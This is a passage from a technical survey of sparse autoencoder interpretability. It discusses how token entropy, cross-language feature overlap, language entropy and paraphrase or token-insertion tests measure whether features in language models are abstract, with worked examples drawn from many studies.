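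Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run, taken together, occupy much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they are not simply noise. Each run seems to divide that region differently. An unstable feature's entropy therefore depends partly on how its run happened to divide the region.

### How the counting rule changes the value

Measuring a feature's entropy over its top activations instead of all its firings can change the result by more than the difference between two features. For example, a feature might fire on "dog" half the time and on 256 other tokens the other half, equally often on each. If its activation is nine times as strong on "dog", its top activations are all on "dog", and the method of Heap and colleagues gives an entropy of 0 bits. Gerasimov and colleagues count every firing once, which gives 5 bits. Weighting each firing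 by its strength gives 1.3 bits.

Published values computed from all firings are large. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, measured token entropy over 128,000 tokens of held-out text at layer 3 of Pythia 70M. For features with no close match in an ordinary dictionary, the median was between 7.8 and 8.0 bits, equivalent to more than 200 equally common tokens. Weak firings probably account for much of that variety. The entropy formula can't determine whether these firings are part of the feature's meaning or just background, so that is a matter of judgment.

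Mendoza-Smith also treats low entropy as the good result, because it suggests that a feature has a single meaning, whereas Heap and colleagues associate high entropy with abstraction. A feature that responds to one idea in many wordings would look bad by Mendoza-Smith's standard and good by Heap and colleagues' standard, though both aim to find meaningful features.

How often a feature fires also strongly affects its token entropy. In one of Mendoza-Smith's dictionaries, a group of 20 features had a median firing rate of 32.5% and a median entropy of 10.3 bits. If a feature fires on a third of all text, the tokens it fires on include most of the text's variety, whatever the feature represents. Takahashi and colleagues saw a similar effect in neurons. In their ordinary 24-layer models, average token entropy was highest in the first layers, at about 9.3 to 9.5, fell sharply around layers 5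 to 7 and then rose again to between 8 and 9. In models trained to keep only 64 neurons active per layer, it was between 6 and 7 at nearly every depth. Neurons therefore did not show the same rise with depth that Heap and colleagues found in SAE features, and a change in sparsity alone can shift entropy across the layers.

A small sample can underestimate the entropy of a rare feature. If a feature fires $n$ times, its measured entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 n$, because it can fire on at most $n$ different tokens. Ten firings give at most 3.3 bits, even if the feature would fire on hundreds of different words in a larger sample. In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, that would be 18 and 44 firings, with ceilings of 4.2 and 5.5 bits. Part of any gap in entropy could therefore come from frequency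 alone. Larger samples reduce this problem, and drawing the same number of firings for every feature would remove the difference in ceilings.

Token entropy also depends on word frequency. A feature that fires equally strongly on "dog", "hound" and "canine" has an entropy of 1.6 bits if the words are equally common, but only 0.6 bits if "dog" makes up 90% of the occurrences and the others 5% each. One can average the activation on each token instead of adding it up, as Ma and colleagues do to rank tokens, but an average over one or two occurrences is unreliable, so rare tokens can distort the result.

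Spelling variants raise entropy without adding meaning. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "note", "Note" and the same words with a space in front. Four such variants in equal shares give 2 bits, as much as four synonyms in equal shares. One of the printed features from the trained Pythia model, in layer 24, has passages that all contain "note" or "Note", mostly in phrases like "note that". Its entropy is 0.448, almost the same as the 0.449 for the noise-control feature for assorted parts of speech. The passages are only a sample, and the feature may respond to more than they show, but one word with and without a capital letter may account for much of its entropy.

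Cho and colleagues partly address this problem by merging inflected forms and ignoring capitalisation and leading spaces when they count a feature's top tokens. Merging inflected forms would reduce the entropy of the "dog" and "dogs" feature from 0.47 bits to 0.

Merging variants does not help when a tokenizer splits a word into pieces. The five passages printed for one feature from layer 28 of the trained Pythia model are all about Procter & Gamble. The feature's entropy is 0.423, slightly above the house-number feature's 0.414, probably because the company's name takes several tokens. With a larger vocabulary, the name might take fewer tokens, and a feature for it could then have lower entropy without being less abstract. Heap and colleagues' comparisons avoid this problem because all the Pythia models share one tokenizer, but a comparison of Pythia with Gemma would not.

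A feature's token entropy depends on how the tokenizer splits words, and dividing by the largest possible entropy, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, would not correct for this. That maximum is about 15 bits for 32,000 tokens and 18 bits for 256,000, but the entropy of a feature for one company name is far below either and depends on how the tokenizer splits that name. Assigning each firing to the whole word that contains it would work better, at least in languages that put spaces between words. Even then, "dog" and "perro" would count as different outcomes, so a feature for one animal in five languages would have the same entropy as a feature for five unrelated words.

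## Activation across languages

Running the same text through a model in two languages tests abstraction more directly than token entropy does, because translation replaces almost every word but keeps most of the meaning. Researchers use two measures based on this idea. Translation overlap is calculated for a layer, and is the share of features active on both a text and its translation, out of all those active on either. Language entropy is calculated for a single feature, and is high when the feature fires equally often in every language. Papers present both as signs of how multilingual a model is, so they are easy to confuse.

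### One score for a layer, another for a feature

To measure translation overlap, researchers list the features that fire on a text and those that fire on its translation. For two sets of active features $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose 200 features are active on an English paragraph, 180 on its French translation and 90 on both. Then 200 + 180 − 90 = 290 features are active on at least one version, and the overlap is 90/290, or 0.31. That may sound low, but half of the features active in French are also active in English.

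Language entropy uses the entropy formula with languages as the outcomes. If a share $p_l$ of a feature's firings falls in language $l$, and there are $L$ languages, the normalized score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l.$$

The normalized entropy of a feature's firings across languages runs from 0, for a feature that fires in only one language, to 1, for a feature that fires equally often in all of them. A feature with 80% of its firings in English and 5% in each of four other languages has an entropy of 1.12 bits. The maximum for five languages is 2.32 bits, so the score is 0.48. The feature scores near the middle of the range even though it fires 16 times as often in English as in any other language.

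The score also requires equal amounts of text in each language. In a sample that is 90% English, with 2.5% in each of four other languages, a feature that fires at the same rate in every language would have 90% of its firings in English and score 0.29 instead of 1.

High language entropy doesn't imply high translation overlap, or vice versa. The word "pain" means suffering in English and bread in French. A single-token feature for "pain" could fire equally often in both languages and so have the highest possible language entropy. But on a paragraph about a bakery, it might fire only in the French version, which would lower the translation overlap. Language entropy doesn't use translations, so it can't show that a feature responds to the same thing in every language. Translation overlap compares matching texts, but it is a single number for hundreds of features and doesn't identify which ones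 fire in both versions.

### Translated paragraphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) measured translation overlap in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each feature reads the input to one layer's MLP and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

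They first gave the model three prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to remain in the simplified diagrams of all three computations. A feature can therefore be active in several languages but matter much more in some of them.

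To find out whether features were commonly shared across languages, the researchers collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each text. For each pair of languages, they then measured the feature overlap between versions of the same paragraph at each layer. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

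Overlap was highest in the middle layers. The first and last layers were much more language-specific, which would make sense if the model first assembles words from tokens and later chooses words in a particular language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a similar peak in the middle layers for features associated with toxic text, though the amount of sharing varied between language pairs.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap between languages than a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet. This fits the idea that larger models have more abstract features, but the comparison covers only two models, each with its own dictionary, so some of the difference could come from the dictionaries.

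The baseline matters because some overlap appears between any two texts. If every feature fired on a random fraction $p$ of paragraphs, regardless of their content, the expected overlap between two paragraphs would be about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

Even texts with nothing in common will have a high overlap in a layer whose features fire often. The expected overlap is 0.05 for features that fire on a tenth of paragraphs and 0.33 for features that fire on half of them.

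*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) shows how much the baseline can vary between models. Serbian uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a sentence can be written in either without changing its meaning. Karne compared both forms of 30 sentences in Google's Gemma 3 models, using dictionaries of 65,536 features throughout. From the smallest model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the overlap between the two forms of a sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the baseline, the overlap between unrelated sentences in the two alphabets, fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The difference between them grew from 0.08 to 0.44, so the 0.15 rise in raw overlap understates how much better the largest model detects the shared content.

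### Why longer texts overlap more

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) returned to the paragraph experiment in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. They found that overlap increases with the length of the text and considered two explanations.

The score may include activations unrelated to meaning. Features may fire weakly because the dictionary is imperfect, or they may track position in the text. A longer text gives every feature more chances to fire at least once, so more features end up in both sets. Alternatively, the model may build a fuller representation as it processes more text, and that representation may be more similar across languages.

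To decide between the two explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentence of an English paragraph with the first sentence of its French translation, then did the same for the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so the first explanation predicts roughly equal overlaps. The last sentences overlapped more, as the context explanation predicts, because by then the model has the rest of the paragraph as context.

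Jermyn and Gurnee found that the active features overlapped less between unrelated last sentences than between unrelated first sentences, so more context increased the overlap only for translations. This is evidence against position as the explanation for the increase. The last sentence of any paragraph comes late in the text, and features that activate late in a text in either language would also have increased the overlap between unrelated last sentences.

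This is good evidence that context contributes to the trend. It doesn't rule out that chance firings in longer texts also contribute, because comparing single sentences removes the effect of length without measuring it. Either way, overlap measured on whole paragraphs isn't comparable with overlap measured on single sentences, even in the same model.

### Language entropy from layer to layer

Shared features might exist only because English dominates the training data and the model converts its input into something close to English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four of the models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of their training data, and the other languages had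 equal shares of the rest. They trained another 12-layer model without English, and smaller four-layer models on translated short stories.

For each transcoder feature, they counted the 16-token sequences in each language on which the feature fired at least once. These counts give the shares $p_l$ in the language entropy formula. They did this both for the 100 sequences that activated the feature most strongly and for a general sample balanced across the five languages. They then averaged the entropies in each layer, giving more weight to features that fire more often.

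In the 12-layer models, average language entropy was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output. The curve had much the same shape whether English made up 90% or 20% of the data. It also appeared in the model trained without English, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared features can therefore develop without English, at least in models of this size.

The four-layer models had similar scores in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the rise and fall occurs only in models above some minimum size. But the four-layer models differed from the others in depth, number of parameters and training text, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

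The weighting makes the fall in the late layers harder to interpret. The team found a small number of features, mostly in late layers, that fire on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language and help the model produce output in that language. Suppose a layer has 100 features that each fire on 1% of the tokens in all five languages, and five features that each fire on every token of a different language. The plain average of their scores is 0.95. But each of those five fires on 20% of all tokens, so together they count as much as the other 100, and the weighted average is 0.5. Late layers could have a low average even if most of their features were still multilingual.

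The choice of sample matters more in the earliest layers. Most first-layer features respond to a single token, yet they scored higher on the general sample than on their top 100 sequences. Harrasse and colleagues think this is because these features also fire on unrelated tokens in other languages. Counting every firing can make a feature tied to one English word look multilingual, so their main results use the top sequences.

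They also report that between 77% and 84% of the features specific to another language are also specific to English, a result that is easy to mistake for translation overlap. They define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences it fires on are in that language. A feature could meet this condition for two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each, so percentages this high don't fit the definition.

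### Whether the model uses what it shares

Both measures record when features fire, but a feature could fire in every language without affecting what the model does. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested for an effect by removing features from the middle layer of two models with 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23, built for 23 languages.

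They started with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Each probe detected one grammatical property, such as number, tense or gender, in one language. For each probe, they estimated which SAE features influenced its output most and kept the top 32. For the same property, the overlap between languages reached 0.5, which means about 21 of the 32 features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. For comparison, different grammatical properties shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average.

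The team then removed every feature in Llama 3 that was influential in at least two languages, which reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, described in the paper as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a fairly small set of widely shared features accounted for most of the effect. The ranking used to select this quarter also included how strongly each feature influenced the probes, so some of the drop may come from the features' strength rather than from how many languages share them.

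Researchers add probes to a model from outside, so these results show that shared features carry grammatical information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does use it, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single shared feature to an artificial value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other properties. For some concepts one feature was not enough, and some features with a strong effect on the probes had little effect on the model's output.

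Lindsey and colleagues got a similar result with meaning instead of grammar. They replaced the antonym features in English, French and Chinese prompts with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Like the translation experiment, this required activations well above their natural level, here six times as high. The shared features can control the output in several languages, but such strong interventions don't show how much the model depends on those features in ordinary use.

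### Different model families, different amounts of sharing

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) compares five models from four families on grade-school mathematics problems. Each model attempted the problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and wrote out its reasoning in the same language as the problem. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 per model. They trained an SAE on each selected layer and compared the active features across languages at positions equally far from the end of the reasoning.

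Each SAE keeps 128 features active at a time. The study divides the number of features active in both languages by 128, whereas translation overlap divides it by the number active in at least one. If the study's fraction is $s$, the translation overlap is $s/(2 - s)$, so a shared fraction of 50% corresponds to an overlap of 0.33. The table gives the published fractions and the overlaps calculated from them.

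| Model | Layers tested | Shared fraction | Approximate overlap | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15–30 | 87–96% | 0.77–0.93 | Slight fall |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16–26 | 11–62% | 0.06–0.45 | Strong rise |
| Qwen3 4B | 21–34 | 13–51% | 0.07–0.35 | Strong rise |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–20 | 1–17% | 0.01–0.09 | Early rise, then uneven |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11–27 | 4–6% | 0.02–0.03 | Flat |

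Sharing across languages differs greatly between models of similar size. The two Qwen models have similar curves, which suggests that model family matters more than the number of parameters. Their sharing is still rising at the last layers tested, whereas sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku peaks in the middle layers.

Gemma shares about 90% of its active features even between different problems, so its high overlap between languages reflects little about any particular problem and does not show that Gemma reasons far more abstractly than Llama. Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether one language's shared features could stand in for another's, by swapping their values and measuring the change in the model's next-token prediction. In the Gemma layer they checked, values from a different problem changed the prediction slightly less than values from the same problem in another language.

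The method may also have inflated some of the figures. Bogdanov and Huang trained their SAEs on rescaled activations but applied them to activations at their original scale in the main comparison. When they repeated the test on a few layers with rescaling, the number of shared features changed, and the test gave no usable result for Gemma. The gap between families may be real, but its size is uncertain.

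Overlap also depends on how one trains the dictionary. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of SAEs with an added term that rewards similar features for the same problem in different languages. In the last layer tested, the shared fraction rose from 16% to 39% in Phi and from 4% to 17% in Llama, although the language models were unchanged. Across all the models, these SAEs made swapping less disruptive per shared feature in only 39 of 78 layers, so higher overlap did not reliably mean that features were more interchangeable between languages.

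### Shared without being abstract, abstract without being shared

Some parts of a text stay the same in translation. "1937" is the same in English, French and usually Chinese, and many names keep their spelling in languages that share an alphabet. A feature for the token "1937" would count toward translation overlap and could have a high language entropy, even though it responds to only one token. Bogdanov and Huang found that many of the features their models shared most consistently fired on the full stop or colon near the final answer. Others fired on the verb that introduces the answer, such as "is", "ist" or "es". These verb features generalize across different words, but they concern the layout of a solution rather than the mathematics.

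An unrelated-text baseline corrects for only part of this problem. Two unrelated paragraphs both contain commas and full stops, so punctuation features also raise the baseline. But unrelated paragraphs are less likely than translations to share names and dates, so features for those still make translations look more alike than unrelated texts. Pairs such as English and Chinese are better evidence than English and French because fewer names are written the same way in both, although digits still can be. A stricter baseline would pair each paragraph with one on a different subject that mentions the same names and numbers.

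An abstract feature can also have a low language entropy. Chinese normally requires a measure word between a number and a noun, and the right one depends on the kind of object. A feature for measure words could respond to many different words in many contexts, yet fire only in Chinese and have a language entropy of 0. In the five languages that Harrasse and colleagues used, a feature for grammatical gender might fire equally in German, French and Arabic but not in English or Chinese. It would score only 0.68, despite covering every language in the sample that has grammatical gender. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that languages can also divide the same category differently. Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, for example, so even a good feature for case might not transfer neatly between them.

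Social uses of language raise a similar problem. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) listed the 100 features most associated with slang in each of English, Hebrew and Russian. At the two layers tested, only 9 and 10 features were on all three lists, while about 210 were on just one. The small overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, since shuffling the labels for slang and literal text gave an average of 0.74 shared features and never more than 7. But the overlap doesn't show whether the other features detect particular slang words or represent something general about informal speech in one language.

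Features with low language entropy can still be meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used almost the same formula to search for language-specific features. They found 540 among the two million features in their dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B. The count is low partly because they required a feature to fire on more than 10% of the tokens in its language and at less than half that rate in every other language. The more language-specific features, which have lower language entropy, tended to have better auto-interpretability scores.

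### Training data and tokenizers

How widely a feature is shared also depends on how much of each language the model has seen. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences to test whether features of Gemma 3 27B that fire on English and Russian also fire on Serbian. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose written explanation named a topic. On average across four layers, these features failed to fire on a rewording of the English sentence 10.1% of the time and on the original Russian translation 15.3% of the time. For Serbian, the failure rate was 22.2% in the Latin alphabet and 26.1% in Cyrillic.

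The selection favors English and Russian, so it exaggerates the gap between them and Serbian. But it doesn't favor either Serbian alphabet, and the difference between the two alphabets can't come from meaning. Karne attributes it to training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages and Serbian of less than 0.3%, and probably less than half of Serbian text is in Cyrillic. The order of the failure rates fits this explanation, but Karne did not train models on different mixtures to test it.

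Harrasse and colleagues varied the mixture of training languages and found that whether a language shares a particular concept can depend on the mixture, even when the average curve hardly changes. In most languages, a prompt asking for the opposite of "men" activated a group of features connecting men and women. The Arabic prompt did not activate this group in the model trained on 90% English, but it did when the English share was 50%. When the researchers activated the missing features artificially, the model gave the right Arabic answer.

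Two studies of the same model may also find different overlaps if they trained their dictionaries on different mixes of languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs mainly on English, while Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of all five languages because they expected an unbalanced sample to bias the features toward the dominant language.

Tokenizers affect the early layers most. Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of each language, but it still split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English. They classed 89% of the Arabic tokens as fragments with no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. The Arabic for "the radar" became three pieces, roughly "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The model's first layers, up to layer 3, put such words back together. Low overlap between Arabic and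 English in those layers may therefore reflect where the tokenizer cuts words, and a different tokenizer could change it.

In the 300-sentence study, Karne found an average overlap of 0.73 between the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a Serbian sentence. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found little overlap, at any layer of Llama 3.2 1B, between text in a language's native script and the same language in Latin letters. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different models and counted different features. Karne included every feature active at the end of the sentence, while the Llama comparison covered only features associated with a particular language. Those features could easily depend on the alphabet even if the features for what the sentence is about do not. People also regularly write Serbian in both alphabets, whereas romanized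 text in many other languages is rare.

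## Paraphrase and token-insertion tests

An abstract feature should stay active when only the wording of a text changes. Paraphrasing a text in its own language is a milder test of this than translation, because more of the original words remain, but it avoids differences between languages in tokenization and training data. An abstract feature should also stay off when its usual words appear in text about something else. Researchers check this by token injection, which inserts the feature's trigger tokens into unrelated text.

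A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A feature for the word "bridge" stays active in any paraphrase that keeps the word, but it also switches on when someone inserts "bridge" into a recipe. A feature for the exact phrase "in light of the above" stays off when those words are scattered through a recipe, but almost any rewording of the phrase switches it off. A feature that fires on all text passes both tests, because neither rewording nor insertion changes its activation. Detecting such a feature requires checking whether it also fires on unrelated text.

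### Choosing features that seem to track reasoning

Ma and colleagues applied both tests to features that supposedly track a model's reasoning. Earlier work had mostly found such features by comparing step-by-step reasoning with other text. But reasoning text is also full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that detects one of these words would also show a large difference between the two.

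The main experiments used two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 4 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained for reasoning. The reasoning texts came from s1K, a set of 1,000 hard math problems with detailed solutions, and from General Inquiry, a set of 6,000 questions on many subjects. The non-reasoning texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in every text.

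They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}.$$

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, they kept the 100 features with the highest $d$. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the features did distinguish the two kinds of text.

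The choice of collection had a large effect on which features qualified. In the same layer of a Gemma 3 model, the top 100 features for s1K and General Inquiry shared only 11 to 32 members. If the comparison mainly picked out reasoning, the two lists should overlap much more.

A better-matched comparison would reduce this problem. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) looked for features related to personality by comparing pairs of sentences that share the same background and syntax but describe opposite behavior, such as extraverted and introverted responses to one situation. This removes most differences in style, though the two behaviors still need different words. Ma and colleagues did not test features chosen this way.

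### Inserting the trigger tokens

To find each candidate feature's triggers, Ma and colleagues ranked single tokens and sequences of two or three tokens by the feature's average activation on them. They then inserted some of the top-ranked triggers into non-reasoning texts in eight ways, which included putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, replacing random words with them, and inserting one three-token sequence.

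They compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, again using Cohen's $d$. If a feature's highest activation averages 2 in the original texts and 6 in the altered ones, with a spread of 5, then $d$ is 0.8. The largest $d$ among the eight methods determined the feature's class:

- **Token-driven:** at least 0.8
- **Partially token-driven:** from 0.5 to 0.8
- **Weakly token-driven:** from 0.2 to 0.5
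- **Context-dependent:** below 0.2

The classes also had conditions for statistical significance, but these hardly matter because with 500 texts in each group, even a $d$ of 0.2 has a p-value of about 0.002.

The table gives the percentage of candidates in each class, in the order token-driven / partially / weakly / context-dependent.

| Model | Layer | s1K | General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 54 / 10 / 15 / 21 | 47 / 11 / 25 / 17 |
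| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 23 / 6 / 16 / 55 | 33 / 8 / 15 / 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 | 38 / 16 / 21 / 25 | 29 / 16 / 19 / 36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 58 / 13 / 19 / 10 | 46 / 15 / 18 / 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 63 / 9 / 18 / 10 | 47 / 13 / 18 / 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 66 / 9 / 14 / 11 | 39 / 15 / 18 / 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 46 / 12 / 19 / 23 | 25 / 14 / 20 / 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 37 / 18 / 28 / 17 | 26 / 17 / 24 / 33 |
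| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 8 / 9 / 29 / 54 | 6 / 4 / 33 / 57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 2 / 18 / 36 / 44 | 1 / 7 / 35 / 57 |

Ma and colleagues' main result is that 45% to 90% of candidates in the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models responded to injection, counting every feature with a $d$ of at least 0.2. The share was as low as 43% in the Gemma 2 models, and it was 95% and 96% in one Gemma 3 layer when Ma and colleagues ranked candidates by other measures.

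The headline result also combines large and small effects. In Gemma 2 2B, 43% of the General Inquiry candidates responded, but only 1% were token-driven. In Gemma 3 4B at layer 27, 66% of the s1K candidates were token-driven. The models differ in their dictionaries as well as in size and training, so the table can't show why Gemma 2 features respond less.

The classification seems reproducible. Lin and colleagues reran the s1K test on the DeepSeek model and found 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, almost the same as the original 46, 12, 19 and 23.

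### How to read a response to injection

A large $d$ shows that activation rose relative to its usual spread, but the feature may still be less active than it is in real reasoning. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, Ma and colleagues report an average activation of 417 on ordinary s1K comparison texts, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning texts, so injection closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure injection closed only 36%. A few very active features probably account for most of the rise in the average.

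Some of the response may also come from disturbing the text. All eight methods insert tokens chosen for the feature, so the experiment doesn't show how much random tokens would have raised its activation. In the layer just mentioned, inserting tokens at the start of the text had the strongest effect for 70% of features, and models often process the start of a text differently from the rest.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) shows that unrelated additions to a prompt can change features consistently. Mei and Ma altered 1,000 English prompts in six ways and measured features in a part of each prompt that stayed the same. Some alterations added irrelevant context or wrapped the request in a new format, while others changed punctuation or a few words. Added context and new formats caused larger recurring changes than the small edits in all 27 dictionaries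 they tested, across eight language models. They also selected features that responded consistently. These moved in the expected direction in 95% of new versions, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from the same pool.

The added sentences and formats changed more text than the small edits, so their larger effect is not surprising. For token injection, it matters more that the change usually goes in the same direction, because averaging over 500 texts can't cancel it. Inserting random tokens at the same positions would measure the effect of insertion alone, and subtracting it would isolate the response to the trigger tokens.

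Injection is also a fair test only for concepts that a few words cannot express. The word "wait" is not reasoning, so a reasoning feature should not activate on it. But if someone inserts "Golden Gate Bridge" into a recipe, the text does mention the bridge, and a feature for the bridge should activate. The test would class that feature as token-driven even if it recognizes the bridge in every language and in photographs. Low susceptibility to injection is therefore useful evidence of abstractness for a feature of reasoning or irony, but much less useful for a feature of a place or an animal.

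Features for very common words cause the opposite error. A feature that fires on every comma already reaches its highest activation in most ordinary texts, so inserting more commas changes little, and the test would count the feature as context-dependent. Ma and colleagues partly avoided this by choosing features that were less active on ordinary text, but a test of a whole dictionary would need a separate check for such features.

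### How much activation falls on thirty tokens

Ma and colleagues also calculated token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. Depending on the model, layer and collection, 30% to 78% of the candidate reasoning features had more than half of their activation on those 30 tokens. This range covers only the candidates, not whole dictionaries. Ma and colleagues chose fairly deep layers partly because, in Gemma 3 4B, concentration was lower in the middle layers than near the input or output.

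Across the 14 main settings, the percentage of candidate features with high concentration is almost unrelated to the percentage that responded to injection, with a correlation of about −0.2. In Gemma 3 4B at layer 17, only 32% of the s1K candidates had high concentration, yet 90% responded to injection. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 27, 78% of the General Inquiry candidates had high concentration, but only 64% responded.

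The text used to measure concentration is probably part of the explanation. General Inquiry had the higher share of concentrated features in all seven pairs of settings with the same model and layer. Its printed examples repeat phrases such as "I need to" and "First, I should", and in such text even a context-dependent feature will fire on a small set of words. Token concentration describes where a feature fires in one collection of text, while injection tests whether the words are enough to activate it elsewhere.

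### Why a dictionary might prefer trigger words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect many features to be tied to words. Suppose a reasoning activation has two parts. One is a fixed direction that appears every time, such as the effect of the word "wait". The other varies with the wording and is spread over many perpendicular directions, each with its own dictionary feature.

With the penalty $\lambda$ from the standard training loss, the best value for each feature is its true value minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if the true value is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4 and both parts have a typical length of 1. The penalty reduces the fixed part's value from 1 to 0.8. If the varying part is spread over 100 directions, its values are typically around 0.1, so the penalty sets nearly all of them to zero and leaves only about 1% of the varying part's squared length.

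This argument explains why sparse features favor something stable over something that changes with every example. But it depends heavily on the assumption that the stable part is a word. If the model had a single direction for reasoning across all wordings, the same calculation would preserve that direction too. Ma and colleagues present the argument as motivation for their experiments, and it can't replace the experimental evidence.

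### Paraphrases designed to fail

A further stage tested up to 20 context-dependent features from each setting, 248 in the main experiments. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received each feature's top tokens and several texts that activated it, and proposed a description of what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. Some were texts that contained no reasoning but fit the description, and should therefore activate the feature. The others were paraphrases of reasoning texts, meant to keep the content without activating the feature.

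A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if it activated the feature to less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind. It then classified the feature using all the evidence. It judged none of the 248 to be genuine reasoning features and was highly confident that 236 responded to something else.

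This stage added good evidence that one feature in Gemma 3 4B responds to a way of describing steps, whether or not those steps involve reasoning. The feature fired on an explanation that Jane has seven stickers and gives four away, so "the operation I need to perform is subtraction". It did not fire on a paraphrase that solved the same problem without the first-person narration. It did fire on an account of stocking a break room and tidying cables, written with phrases like "I first comprehensively" and "Next, I thoroughly".

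Another paraphrase for the same feature is less convincing. In the original, the writer considers the state of AI research and which areas have attracted the most attention. The paraphrase gives only a conclusion, that generative AI is advancing quickly. Because it leaves out the process of reaching that conclusion, even a genuine reasoning feature might not activate.

The procedure was designed to find failures and doesn't measure how often they occur. Each feature was tested on up to 50 paraphrases, so a feature could pass 47 and still have the three failures the procedure requires. Most features needed at most two rounds, so at least three of ten paraphrases usually failed. But Gemini wrote those paraphrases to avoid a suspected trigger, which an ordinary rewording might have kept.

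The result also applies only to the label "reasoning". A feature for first-person planning could respond to "I should begin with", "my approach is to" and many similar phrases. It would fail as a reasoning feature but could still represent something more general than a word. Ma and colleagues note that a model may represent reasoning through many features acting together, which tests of individual features would miss.

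### A score for paraphrase robustness

Lin and colleagues turned the paraphrase test into a number. For each firing of a feature, they recorded the original activation, the activation on a paraphrase of similar length, the activation on the original tokens in shuffled order, and the activation on an unrelated text. Retention is the fraction of the activation that remains, after subtracting the unrelated-text baseline:

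$$R(z) = \frac{z - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}.$$

Suppose a feature's activation is 9 on the original text, 7 on the paraphrase, 3 on the shuffled tokens and 1 on unrelated text. Retention is $(7-1)/(9-1) = 0.75$ for the paraphrase and $(3-1)/(9-1) = 0.25$ for the shuffled tokens. Paraphrase robustness is the difference, 0.5. For a whole feature, Lin and colleagues take the median of each kind of retention over all sampled firings, then subtract the shuffled-token median from the paraphrase median.

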